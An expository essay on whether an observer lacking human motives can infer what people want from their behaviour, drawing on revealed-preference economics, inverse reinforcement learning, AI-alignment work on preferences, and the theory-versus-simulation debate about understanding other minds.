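# Inferring human preferences from behaviour without first-person experience of human motivation

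## The question and the terms it depends on

People work out what others want largely by watching what they do. A parent who sees a child push a plate away concludes that the child dislikes the food. The parent and child have a lot in common, since both get hungry and tired and both have wanted things they could not have. Philosophers and social scientists have argued for more than a century about how far such inferences depend on this common nature. The argument now also matters in practice because engineers build software that estimates people's preferences from records of their behaviour. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, computes a set of goals that would explain what someone did. The question is whether an observer without human motives could find out what people want, and what it would need in place of those motives.

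A woman walks past the same shop on 100 evenings and goes in to buy cigarettes on 80 of them. She says that she wants to quit. Anyone who has struggled with a habit will explain this by saying that she wants to stop but usually gives in to the craving, and will probably reach that explanation without noticing any reasoning. To an observer who has never craved anything, her purchases and her remark seem to conflict. Perhaps the purchases show what she prefers and the remark is politeness, or perhaps the remark is sincere and the purchases are lapses. The question is how this observer could tell which explanation is right.

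### Behaviour, preference and motive

Behaviour is anything an observer could record from outside, such as entering the shop, paying or walking on. It includes her remark about quitting, because speaking is something she does, and people say things for many reasons other than that they are true.

A preference is a person's ranking of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Preferences* (2006), describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to someone, so "smoking is worse than not smoking" states no preference unless it is someone's ranking. It is comparative because it ranks one option against another, so "she likes cigarettes" doesn't state a preference either. In the woman's case, it matters a good deal which options an observer compares. She may prefer a packet tonight to no packet tonight and also prefer life as a non-smoker to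 life as a smoker, although a smoke-free life consists of evenings without a packet.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. A person's revealed preference is the ranking their choices imply, assuming those choices are consistent. If a preference were nothing more than this, much of the puzzle about the woman would disappear. Her purchases would have no hidden ranking behind them for an observer to miss, and an observer who had never craved anything would be at no disadvantage. The 20 evenings would still need explaining, perhaps by different options on those days, and her remark about quitting would count only as another choice, about what to say. Most economists did not follow Samuelson that far, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a psychological reading of preference now appears to dominate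 in both economics and psychology. How far choices determine a preference is therefore part of the dispute, and a definition should not settle it in advance.

She may also lack a complete ranking. Reflection would fill some gaps in a person's preferences in only one way and could fill others in several ways. Some gaps would remain because the person cannot compare the alternatives. If the woman has never managed to weigh tonight's relief against her health twenty years from now, an observer who reports that she "really" prefers either one has invented that preference.

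A motive is the desire, need or emotion that moves a person to act. The same behaviour can come from different motives. In *Definition of Sociology* (1994), a reprint of a text more than a century old, the German sociologist Max Weber gives the example of a man chopping wood, who may be earning a wage, stocking up on firewood or working off a fit of rage. The woman may go into the shop because she craves nicotine, or because the shopkeeper is the only person she talks to all day. Weber defines a motive more broadly, as whatever seems to the actor or to an observer an adequate ground for the conduct, but he warned that the motives people are conscious of may conceal, even from themselves, the ones that drive them.

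Motives can also conflict, and a person can take sides among them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt based an account of the will on this in 1971. Course notes from Pomona College explain the main distinction. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke, while a second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a first-order desire. Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. One wishes that the desire for the drug did not move him, and can say that "a force other than his own" moves him. The other has never considered whether he wants the desire to move him. An observer who recorded only their drug-taking might find no difference between them.

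On Frankfurt's account, the woman's purchases and her remark are compatible. She has a desire for cigarettes, which she acts on most evenings, and a second-order desire to be rid of that desire. The second desire isn't necessarily what she really wants. The Pomona College notes include a question for students about whether second-order desires are always what a person really wants. A woman might, for example, enjoy smoking and wish to stop only because her family has taught her to be ashamed of it.

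Emotions are reactions such as fear, anger or shame. They usually combine a feeling with changes in the body and a push towards some kind of action, and this push makes them motives. Craving is closer to hunger than to anger, but it has the same mixture, including the feeling of, for example, badly wanting a cigarette. Psychologists sometimes call emotional and social thinking "hot" and the rest "cold". *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* (2022), a review of research on people and machines, suggests that an observer can approach another mind coldly, by intellectual inference, or hotly, by drawing on the observer's own motivations, and that the two interact.

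Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to others. The term comes from two psychologists, Premack and Woodruff (1978), who wanted to know whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because attributing them to others can help predict behaviour. The word implies nothing about how the ability works, and some philosophers and psychologists think that people exercise it mostly by simulation, reusing their own mental processes to model another person's.

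The woman's purchases depend on her beliefs as much as on her desires. If she thinks an occasional cigarette is harmless, or that stopping in the new year will be easy, her purchases are weaker evidence of how she ranks smoking against health than they would be if she knew the risks.

### Three tasks for an observer

"Knowing what she wants" can mean three different things. It can mean predicting whether she will buy cigarettes tomorrow. It can mean identifying what she wants, including how the purchases and the wish to quit fit together. It can also mean judging what would make her life go better.

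The shopkeeper can easily predict her purchases. Guessing "she will buy" every evening would have been right on 80 of the 100, and noting paydays or bad weather might improve on that. Suppose the shopkeeper then concludes that she is fond of cigarettes and offers her a discount on a carton of ten packets, which she takes. The shopkeeper predicted her behaviour well but, if her wish to quit was sincere, misread what she wants and made it harder for her to get it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, make the same point about computer models, using the example of a person who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what they value. They trace the danger to treating human errors as random. If a bias regularly stops someone from choosing the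 option they prefer, an observer who expects only random errors will conclude that they never preferred it.

An observer can also be right about what a person wants and still predict her behaviour badly. A close friend may correctly believe that she wants to quit, but predict each evening that she will walk past and be wrong four times out of five.

The second task is awkward because there is nothing to check an answer against. Tomorrow evening will show whether the shopkeeper's prediction was right, but no later event will show as plainly what she wanted. Her own word is good evidence, though people can be mistaken about themselves. Weber thought that when motives conflict, an observer often cannot estimate their relative strength even roughly, and that only the outcome gives solid ground for judging it. That is sound advice for working out which motive was stronger on a given evening, but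 it does not help determine which one she would stand by.

Judging what would serve her is harder still because people disagree about what makes a life good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three views of welfare. If welfare depends on material conditions, the observer should look at her lungs and her bank balance. If it depends on mental states such as happiness, the observer has to weigh the misery of giving up against any contentment that follows. If it is the satisfaction of her wishes, the third task is close to the second, but the two can differ because wishes can rest on false information. For example, she may want to switch to a brand that she wrongly believes is safe.

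Defenders of the wish-based view usually answer that what counts is her "ideally considered" preferences, the ones she would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with good information and no errors of reasoning. According to the encyclopedia, there seems to be no easy way to work these out from her actual preferences and circumstances. Some of her preferences are also not about herself. If she wants to quit so that her daughter will not start, satisfying that wish may do more for the daughter than for her.

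So an observer could know exactly what she wants and still give bad advice, while a doctor could be right that quitting would be good for her without knowing whether she wants to quit.

### Three senses of understanding a motive

Much of the disagreement about observers who lack human motives comes from an ambiguity in the word "understand". Understanding the woman's craving can mean knowing that the sight of a packet can set it off, that it passes if she waits, and that it can overturn a decision she made sincerely that morning. It can also mean being able to run a process like craving, so that, given her situation as input, something in the observer is drawn to the near reward at the expense of the plan, much as she is. Or it can mean having felt craving and knowing what it is like.

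Knowing about a motivation, having felt it, being able to recall it, and behaving as if moved by it do not always occur together. A pharmacologist who has never smoked may know more about nicotine than any smoker. A former smoker has felt the craving but may hold false beliefs about it, and after thirty years may be unable to recall how it felt. One could write a computer program that chooses near rewards over later ones in the same pattern as humans, without settling whether the program felt anything. Frankfurt describes a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, without wanting to take the drug. This doctor presumably knows a good deal about craving already but believes that something is still missing.

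Is the doctor right? Having felt craving might be necessary for understanding the patients, it might only be a quicker way to learn what books and interviews could also teach, or it might make no difference. Being able to run the process might likewise be necessary, merely useful, or irrelevant. For some purposes, even correct knowledge about craving might be unnecessary.

The answer may differ across the three tasks. The shopkeeper can predict an ordinary evening from the tally alone, without any notion of craving. If the shop doubles its prices or the woman's father dies of lung cancer, the tally includes no similar case, and it then seems useful to know about craving or to be able to simulate something like it. To say what she wants, an observer has to decide whether the 80 purchases express her values or go against them. It is hard to see how anyone could do that without knowing that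 desires can override values, but an observer might learn this from testimony.

The case for needing felt experience is probably strongest in the third task. Someone who advises her to quit must weigh weeks of withdrawal against years of better health, and a person who has never felt withdrawal might know exactly how long it lasts and still misjudge how bad it is. But people who have felt withdrawal disagree about how bad it is, so having felt it cannot be enough to judge it correctly.

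Experience might also be necessary for different reasons. An observer might need it only because nobody has yet written down what smokers know, in which case better records would remove the need. Or an observer might need it because part of what smokers know cannot be put into words. Weber allowed for the second possibility with mystical experiences, which he thought people who are not susceptible to them cannot fully understand.

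### The case for each side

On one view, we understand others because we are like them. Each person knows one human mind from the inside and can use it as a guide to the rest. John Stuart Mill thought of this as an argument from analogy. I know what goes on in me when I reach for a cigarette, so when I see her reach for one, I infer that something similar goes on in her. The philosopher Theodor Lipps rejected that account and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on empathy, made empathy the primary means of knowing other minds. On both accounts, the observer relies mainly on their own nature. Such an observer need not store a body of facts about what makes people tick because, as the same encyclopedia's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) puts it, "we just do the ticking for them". That saves effort, and it works in situations nobody has met before. Perhaps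 most important, it narrows the range of explanations to consider. Countless explanations fit 80 purchases and a remark about quitting, but a human observer thinks of temptation at once. An observer who had never been tempted would have to pick it out from all the others.

The opposing view is that an observer can predict people without being one, just as astronomers predict the planets from observations and a correct theory. The blog post *Knowledge and Imagination* quotes two sociologists who say that physical scientists do not find it productive to imagine being an electron or a cell to explain its behaviour. Weber thought imaginative participation a great help but denied that it was essential, and quoted the saying that "one need not have been Caesar in order to understand Caesar". Relying on likeness can also mislead. Premack and Woodruff describe an observer who asks what he himself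 would do in the other's place, and so gives the same answer whoever the other is. A lifelong non-smoker who did this with the woman would predict 100 evenings without a purchase, whereas an observer with no cravings would at least not mistake its own for hers.

The comparison with astronomy is strongest for the first of the three tasks. A planet has no preferences for an astronomer to miss, but the shopkeeper who correctly predicts the woman's purchases may still miss what she cares about most. Weber held that a regularity in human conduct, however precisely one can calculate it, remains an "incomprehensible statistical probability" until someone grasps its meaning. A defender of the astronomer's approach can accept this and reply that an observer could learn the meaning through a better theory, one that covers temptation and regret as well as purchases. That reply depends on whether someone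 who has never been tempted could arrive at such a theory and tell that it was true of the woman.

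## Predicting choices without asking about motives

Many economists have held that a science of choice needs no theory of temptation or regret. To predict what people will buy, they argue, an observer, human or not, needs only a record of what people bought before, the prices they faced and the assumption that their choices are consistent. A piece on the limits of this approach (Oxford University Press, 2025) describes a hypothetical captor who offers people root beer or Tom Collins mix for pressing a lever. To an observer from Mars, these people would look just like a caged rat that prefers root beer. According to the piece, the approach can answer questions such as what happens to purchases when a price rises, but it leaves out people's purposes. Defenders of the approach reply that leaving them out does not make predictions worse.

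### Reading preferences off choices

*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that Samuelson's theory of revealed preference infers preferences from choices, reversing the order of older theories of demand. This requires the choices to be consistent, and Samuelson's condition for consistency is now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. If someone buys basket A when they could have afforded basket B, they reveal a preference for A over B. Under the weak axiom, they must then never buy B when they could afford A.

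Suppose the woman who buys cigarettes spends £60 a week on them and cinema tickets. In week 1 a packet costs £10 and a ticket £5, and she buys four of each. In week 2 a packet costs £5 and a ticket £10.

| Basket | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 4 packets, 4 tickets | £60 | £60 |
| B: 8 packets, 2 tickets | £90 | £60 |
| C: 2 packets, 5 tickets | £45 | £60 |

If she buys B in week 2, her choices are consistent. She could have afforded A, so she prefers B to A, and she did not buy B in week 1 because it would have cost £90. If she buys C in week 2, she violates the axiom. In week 1 she chose A although C would have cost only £45, and in week 2 she chose C although she could still afford A. Assuming she would always rather have more than less, no fixed ranking could produce both purchases.

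In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a set of purchases has no contradictions of this kind, even across a chain of several baskets, an observer can give each basket a number so that the person always buys the affordable basket with the highest number. Economists call this number utility, though it does not have to measure pleasure or anything else in the person's mind.

### "As if" and "mindless economics"

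Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of this attitude in 1953. He argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by whether its assumptions are realistic. An expert billiards player makes shots as if he knew the equations for the paths of the balls. We can predict his shots well by assuming he does, although nobody believes he solves equations at the table. In the same way, an economist can assume that shoppers maximise utility without claiming they calculate anything.

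The comparison depends on the player being an expert. The equations give the best shot, and they predict his shots because he rarely misses. If he always hit a little to the left, the predictions would be wrong until someone added that error to the equations. Friedman could accept this correction, since the equations would still involve no claim about the player's mind. The economist McFadden describes the traditional theory of consumer choice, which takes this approach, as empirically successful and as the foundation of most economic policy, though he adds that evidence from psychology and neurology now challenges it.

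Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer went further in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), an essay that had circulated since 2005 and responded to neuroeconomics, which brings brain research into the study of choice. They argue that a theory based on psychology adds nothing unless it leads to new predictions about choices, which economists can then test on choices. The economics blog Noahpinion quotes this argument at length in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015). In their view, economists may take ideas from psychology, but a brain scan cannot refute a theory of choice. Econlib (2006), though critical of the essay as a whole, agrees that results in one field cannot contradict a field with a different subject, just as a study of cats could not disprove a theorem about prime numbers.

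Gul and Pesendorfer also decline to judge what would serve people better than their own choices, and call welfare advice of that kind "a form of social activism". But they need not conclude that the woman simply likes smoking. Their 2001 model of temptation relies only on choices, including choices about which options to have later. If she walks home by a longer route that avoids the shop, she gives up the option of buying cigarettes, and an observer can take this as evidence that the option tempts her. The evidence is stronger if she takes the detour only when the shop is open, because she is then unlikely to be doing it for the walk.

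Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots, pans and other broken objects, but their theories are about how people lived. An economist could likewise test a theory only on choices and still make claims about beliefs and desires. Similarly, few people doubt that electrons exist, though nobody sees them directly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks the comparison with electrons is unnecessary, because beliefs and desires are already part of everyday reality, like tables and chairs.

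Dietrich and List also see no reason for economists to use only choices as evidence, and *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already uses other kinds. In *The case for mindful economics*, Camerer gives an example from brain research, responding to Gul and Pesendorfer's objection that neuroeconomists had no case of a brain scan measuring something like a person's attitude to risk. He and his colleagues had studied ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles with unknown odds. They estimated each participant's aversion from choices about money, and found that participants with less of it had less activity in a region at the front of the brain. Extending the trend to zero activity gave a predicted score of 0.85 for people with damage to that region. The choices of such patients, whom they tested later, gave a score of 0.82.

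The close match is evidence against the claim that economists can learn about choices only from choices, but one match does not show that scans are generally useful for predicting them. Camerer himself describes the help from brain activity in a study of consumer purchases as modest, and Noah Smith wrote on Noahpinion in 2015 that he could not think of a case in which neuroscience had contributed much to economics. The match also does not support the view that an observer needs human feelings, since an observer without them could read a scan as well as anyone.

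### Belief, commitment and habit

A more basic objection to revealed preference, made by Hausman, is that a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. Romeo drinks poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. An observer who knew she was alive and ignored his beliefs would have to conclude that he preferred death to a life with her.

Economists can answer that an observer should look at more choices. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if someone's choices among gambles meet certain conditions, an observer can work out how likely the person thinks each event is and how much they value each outcome. Someone who would rather win £100 if it rains tomorrow than £100 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely. But this inference works only if the prize is worth the same to them in either case. If the woman would rather win £1,000 if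 she stays healthy than £1,000 if she gets lung cancer, she may think cancer is unlikely, or she may think the money would be of little use to her if she had it.

Noahpinion describes the same difficulty in finance. Stock market returns are slightly predictable over long periods. Some economists attribute this to changes in investors' willingness to take risk, and others to irrational expectations. In the standard equation, *p* = E[*mx*], the price *p* is the expected value of a product in which *m* depends on investors' preferences and *x* on their expectations. A change in either can move the price, so prices alone cannot show which one changed, but a survey of investors' expectations might. If the survey answers also helped to predict prices, even economists who cared only about prediction would have a reason to use them.

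People also choose things that they don't expect to make them better off. *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If you try to stop the police torturing prisoners, you act from sympathy if hearing about the torture makes you ill, because your own welfare is then part of the reason. You act from commitment if it makes you feel no worse but you think it is wrong. Economists can reply that the committed person simply prefers a world without torture, and this loses little if the aim is to predict choices. But Sen objects that if every choice counts as a preference, and satisfying preferences counts as welfare, then everyone serves their own interests by definition.

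Habit causes a different problem, because the woman may go into the shop on most evenings without comparing anything. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy responded in 1988 by treating past smoking as part of the situation in which a smoker chooses. In their model, having smoked a lot makes the next cigarette worth more, and a smoker who foresees this should cut down as soon as the government announces a future price rise. Economists can check this prediction against smokers' behaviour. If smokers react only when the price goes up, the model is wrong about how far they look ahead, even if it fits their past purchases.

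Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. He gives the example of a dinner guest who takes an apple when the fruit basket has two but takes nothing when it has one. The guest's preferences seem contradictory, but the choices make sense if the guest has learned not to take the last piece.

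An economist can restore consistency by treating "the last apple" and "an apple when another remains" as different options. But any other detail, such as the colour of the basket, could be used to distinguish options in the same way. If every difference counts, nobody ever faces the same options twice and no choice can be inconsistent. The observer therefore has to know which differences matter to people. People usually know this about apples, but an observer without human experience might have to learn it by watching many meals.

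Economists who claimed to study behaviour alone may have unknowingly drawn on their own experience of preferring things. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), Sen argued that they accept the axioms of revealed preference because the axioms seem reasonable as claims about preferences, not because anyone has confirmed them by observing behaviour.

### When conditions change

Despite these objections, the shopkeeper's tally still works on ordinary evenings. Prediction is harder after a change that the tally does not cover, such as a doubling of the price.

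*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes two ways economists deal with such changes. One is a reduced-form model, which estimates how likely people are to do each thing in each situation, without inferring their preferences or assuming that they are rational. If cigarette prices have often gone up and down, the model can include the price as a variable and predict the effect of another such change. It can't do this if the price has never changed, because the data don't show how people respond to a price change.

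To build a structural model, an economist assumes that people choose whatever they expect to be best for them, and estimates the preferences and beliefs that would explain their behaviour. The economist then changes a price in the model, keeps the preferences the same and calculates what those people would choose. Inverse reinforcement learning relies on much the same assumption to infer preferences from behaviour. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that structural models are better than patterns in past behaviour for predicting the effects of new government policies, because those patterns partly reflect the old policies and may change when the policies do.

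Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has changed so little that past records reveal little about the effect of a large cut. In *Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles*, Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues (2022) estimated a structural model from nearly 39 million observations of how car ownership in Denmark changed from one period to the next. The model covers trade in both new and used cars, so a tax change can affect the whole market. They then ran the model with different taxes and found that a lower tax on new cars would raise total tax revenue. Combined with a higher fuel tax, it would also increase car ownership and overall welfare while reducing driving and carbon dioxide emissions.

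The model fits the data well, but a good fit to choices made under the old tax does not test its predictions about a new one. The model can represent how much a household values a newer car without representing whether the household wants it for safety, for comfort or to impress the neighbours. This gives the economists some support, since none of the simulations needed that information. But if some people buy new cars because the tax makes them expensive, and therefore impressive, cutting the tax would change the preference that the model keeps fixed. An economist who knew nothing about status would have no reason to consider this possibility.

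*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows mathematically how much an agent's past behaviour establishes about its behaviour in new conditions when the observer assumes as little as possible. The paper is about AI agents, but its results do not depend on how the agent works inside. Its main assumptions, which make prediction easier, are that the agent always chooses what it expects to work best, that it is right about the effects of its choices in familiar conditions, and that the observer can see what it is aiming at.

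In one example from Bellot and colleagues, an agent chooses between two treatments, X and Y, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. An observer tries to predict its choice after the patients start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the records, 40% of patients already had that blood pressure, and X worked for all of them and Y for half. The other 60% were treated at a different blood pressure, so the agent could believe anything about how they would respond at the new level. It could expect X to work for between 40% and 100% of all patients, and Y for between 20% and 80%. Because these ranges overlap, the observer cannot tell which treatment the agent will choose. The example includes two agents that would look identical in the records. One expects success rates of 80% for X and 20% for Y and chooses X, while the other expects 40% and 80%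 and chooses Y.

More generally, an observer can rule out a choice only if some alternative would be better even on the worst assumptions about the alternative and the best assumptions about the choice. Let *q* be the share of past cases that already met the new condition, taken to be the same for both treatments, and let *s*<sub>X</sub> and *s*<sub>Y</sub> be the success rates in those cases. The observer can rule out Y only if

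*q* · *s*<sub>X</sub> > *q* · *s*<sub>Y</sub> + (1 − *q*).

The left side is the lowest overall success rate that the agent could expect from X, and the right side is the highest it could expect from Y. So if at most half of the past cases met the new condition, the observer cannot rule out Y even if X always worked and Y never did. If the agent knows that something has changed but nothing is known about the change, no record of its behaviour rules out anything.

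Watching the agent in several environments narrows the ranges, and knowing more about what causes what can narrow them too. But the ranges depend on the assumption that the observer can see the agent's goal, and the woman's goal is in doubt. Bellot and colleagues show that if the observer cannot see the goal, and assumes nothing about how it relates to what they can measure, they cannot predict anything about new conditions.

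These are limits on what an observer can prove. By adding assumptions, people often correctly predict things they could not prove. The economists who studied Danish cars assumed that households' preferences would not change under a new tax. A friend who expects the woman to smoke less after her father dies of lung cancer assumes that she will react roughly as other people do, or as the friend would. The bounds show that past behaviour alone is often not enough, but they do not show which of these assumptions is better.

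### Whether a ranking is enough

Suppose an observer did work out how the woman ranks every option she has faced so far. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a ranking leaves out most of what people value. It calls preference a "thin" concept because it contains only the idea that one thing is better than another, not why. Concepts such as health, beauty and humour are "thick" because they both describe and evaluate a thing. On this view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, so an observer who has only the ranking is unlikely to extend it to new options in ways the person would endorse.

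Suppose a pharmacy starts delivering nicotine patches. If the woman goes to the shop because she craves nicotine, she may order some. If she goes because the shopkeeper is the only person she talks to all day, she probably won't. Her past purchases could be the same in both cases, and so could the ranking an observer would infer from them. Camerer similarly argues that past choices are a poor guide to demand for new products, such as a gadget or a genetically engineered food, that have little in common with anything already on sale.

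Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to putting all of a person's options on a single scale. They give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. This person may not prefer either option, and may not think them equally good. If they did think them equal, a slightly higher salary abroad should settle the matter, but it may well not. They cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete in this way. They propose instead a model in which a person judges the options separately by each value that matters to them, then weighs these judgments against each other where they can, and then acts.

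One defence of rankings is that a single number can summarise many values. The observer could give the woman one weight for nicotine and another for company, and estimate both by comparing evenings when the shopkeeper is there with evenings when a silent assistant is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this approach, but they doubt that values always reduce to features an observer can simply look up. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do.

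The defender can also point out that a single score is compact, whereas a complete list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and would give little guidance about a choice not on it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that any practical alternative must keep this advantage, and they call the assumption that people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences "wildly successful" as a basis for theory. Someone who only wants to predict purchases may accept an approximation that is sometimes wrong, and need not claim that it represents what people value.

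That position is reasonable for predicting purchases in familiar conditions. With the patches, the defender's best option is to estimate separate weights for nicotine and company. But observers can't estimate a weight for company until they think of it as a reason someone might go to a shop. Anyone who has been lonely might think of it quickly, while an observer who had never wanted company would have to get the idea from somewhere else.

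## Two accounts of how people understand each other: theory and simulation

Philosophers and psychologists have two main explanations of how people understand each other, as when a friend guesses that the woman goes to the shop for company. According to theory-theory, people apply a body of knowledge about minds. According to simulation theory, they use their own minds as a model of the other person's. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, compare these to two ways of predicting how a new aeroplane will fly. An engineer can calculate the answer from the plane's specifications and a textbook on aerodynamics, or can put a model of the plane in a wind tunnel and watch. The wind tunnel requires much less theory, but the model has to be like the plane. An observer without human motives might learn the theory, but it would lack a mind similar enough to a human's to use as a model.

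### One prediction, three methods

Suppose the shop closes for repairs. A friend knows that the woman wants cigarettes this evening and that she thinks a petrol station ten minutes away sells them. Will she go there?

A theory-theorist would say that the friend answers this from a general principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on simulation gives the example that if someone wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, they will decide to take that action. The friend fills in the woman's desire and belief and concludes that she will walk to the petrol station. Other principles connect what people see with what they believe. On this view, most people use these principles without being able to state them, just as they speak grammatically without being able to state the rules.

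Theory-theorists disagree about where the principles come from. The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argued in 1992 that children work them out much as scientists would, by forming hypotheses about why people act and revising them when the evidence contradicts them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*, some defenders of this view think children learn about minds with the same general-purpose ability they use to learn about everything else. Others, such as the psychologist Alan Leslie, think the core of the theory is innate and matures in a specialised part of the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes a third possibility, that children acquire the theory from their culture, as they do reading.

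The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed simulation theory in 1986, and Alvin Goldman developed it from 1989 onwards. On their account, the friend imagines wanting a cigarette and believing that the petrol station sells them, then feeds these imagined states into their own decision-making system. The system runs "off-line", without its usual connection to action, and produces an imagined decision to go to the petrol station. The friend attributes that decision to the woman, and needs no principle about desires and beliefs to do so.

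In *Simulating Minds* (2006), Goldman included a step between the last two. The friend looks inward, recognises the result of the simulation as a decision, and only then attributes it to the woman. Gordon thinks this step is unnecessary. In his account, to find out whether the woman believes the petrol station is open, the friend imagines being her and asks only whether it is open.

A friend who hates smoking also has to keep that distaste out of the simulation. Simulation theorists think this takes effort and often fails. People tend to attribute their own knowledge and wishes to others, and simulation theorists count this as evidence for their account, because someone who used their own mind as a model would be likely to make that mistake.

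The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a third option, the intentional stance. The friend treats the woman as a rational agent, asks what someone with her goals and information ought to do, and expects her to do it. People can take this stance towards many kinds of system, including a chess computer, without claiming to know what goes on inside. Here it gives the same answer as the other two methods. It works less well if the woman decided this morning to quit and wants that more than anything. A rational person with that priority would stay at home. To predict that she will go anyway, the friend needs to know how people give in to cravings, which can't be worked out from the idea of rationality alone.

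Since all three methods predict the walk to the petrol station, a correct prediction doesn't show which one the friend used. The methods differ more when the friend works backwards from what the woman did to why she did it. Stich and Nichols describe how the friend could do this by simulation, trying out different desires and beliefs to see which would lead to the same action. Many combinations would, and Gordon and Goldman say that when the evidence fits several explanations, people settle on the one that would be natural for themselves. An observer with different motives would find different explanations natural.

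### What counts as simulation

Simulation is hard to define in a way that keeps it distinct from using a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several attempts, using the example of Lisa, who is looking at a yellow banana while someone elsewhere imagines one.

Goldman (2006) holds that one mental state simulates another if it resembles it in significant respects, such as its content or what it is like to be in it, and if resembling that state is part of its function. Picturing a banana simulates seeing one because picturing has the function of resembling seeing. The simplest definition requires only resemblance, but resemblance works in both directions, so seeing a banana would also count as simulating picturing one, which is absurd.

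The philosopher Susan Hurley objected in 2008 that this definition still fails to exclude theory. The encyclopedia illustrates the problem with Rosanna-the-Super-Reasoner, who also forms an image of a yellow banana. She works out what the image should be from her extensive knowledge of vision, using extraordinary powers of reasoning rather than her visual system. Her image resembles Lisa's experience and has the function of resembling it, so she is simulating by Goldman's definition, even though she is doing what theory-theorists say people do.

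Hurley therefore defined simulation by reuse. The simulating state must come from the same type of mechanism as the original, used for something other than its main purpose. People who picture a banana reuse the system they see with. Rosanna doesn't, so she is not simulating. Reuse alone is also not enough, because someone who pictures the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at her banana reuses their visual system without simulating what Lisa sees. The combined definition requires the state both to resemble the original and to come from reusing the type of mechanism that produced the original.

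Rosanna is a useful model of an observer that knows about people but does not share their psychological machinery. A second Rosanna, for example, might never have craved anything and have no system that could produce a craving. She knows what sets cravings off, how long they last and how they compete with plans, and she works out that the woman will leave for the petrol station at about nine. She has not simulated the woman under the definition, but her answer could still be as good as the friend's, because the definition only classifies ways of reaching an answer. The story gives Rosanna this knowledge without explaining how she got it, so it does not show that anyone could acquire it.

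Heal objects to mentioning mechanisms in the definition. If people turned out to have one system for real decisions and a separate one, working on the same logical principles, for imagined decisions, it would be odd to conclude that they never simulate anyone. Defenders of the combined definition reply that it isn't obvious what to say about such a case, and that a single system is the more economical hypothesis. The choice of definition affects whether a computer could count as simulating a person. By the encyclopedia's definitions, a mechanism is a physical structure, such as a part of the brain, whereas a brain and a computer can both carry out the same process, such as working out the grammar of a sentence. A computer that went through the same steps as the woman would not be simulating her on the combined definition, but it might be on Heal's view.

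### Thinking the subject through

Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, argues for simulation on grounds that do not depend on how the brain works. She says theory-theorists assume that bank rates and people's thoughts about bank rates are separate subjects, so that someone could in principle understand the thoughts without being able to think about the rates. She argues that this is impossible, at least in the usual case, because the ability to think about thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about what those thoughts are about.

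Suppose someone wants to predict the total a careful bookkeeper will write at the bottom of a column of figures. Knowing that bookkeepers want correct totals and believe that adding will produce them helps very little. The person making the prediction has to add up the column. A theory of minds that could make this prediction would have to include arithmetic and, by the same reasoning, every other subject people think about.

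Arithmetic has rules, but nobody could list in advance everything that might affect whether the woman goes to the petrol station. It could be pouring with rain, her former husband might work there, or she might remember a half-full packet in a coat pocket. The principle about desires and beliefs covers all of this with the phrase "other things being equal". Nearly everything else that is true that evening makes no difference. Researchers in artificial intelligence know a version of this difficulty as the frame problem. Heal points out that theory-theorists have to suppose that the problem has a solution people could grasp, and also that everyone already knows this solution without realising it, having learned it "at the mother's knee". It seems simpler to suppose that the friend thinks about the evening as the woman would, and notices what matters in the same way as when making their own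 plans.

Heal allows that people also know some general truths about minds, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But she claims that they cannot get from these to a specific prediction without thinking the matter through for themselves. A theory-theorist could answer that people use a theory to work out what the bookkeeper is trying to do and ordinary arithmetic for the rest. But a theory-theorist who says this accepts most of what Heal is arguing for. She does not claim to have proved that nobody could know a theory detailed enough to yield such predictions on its own.

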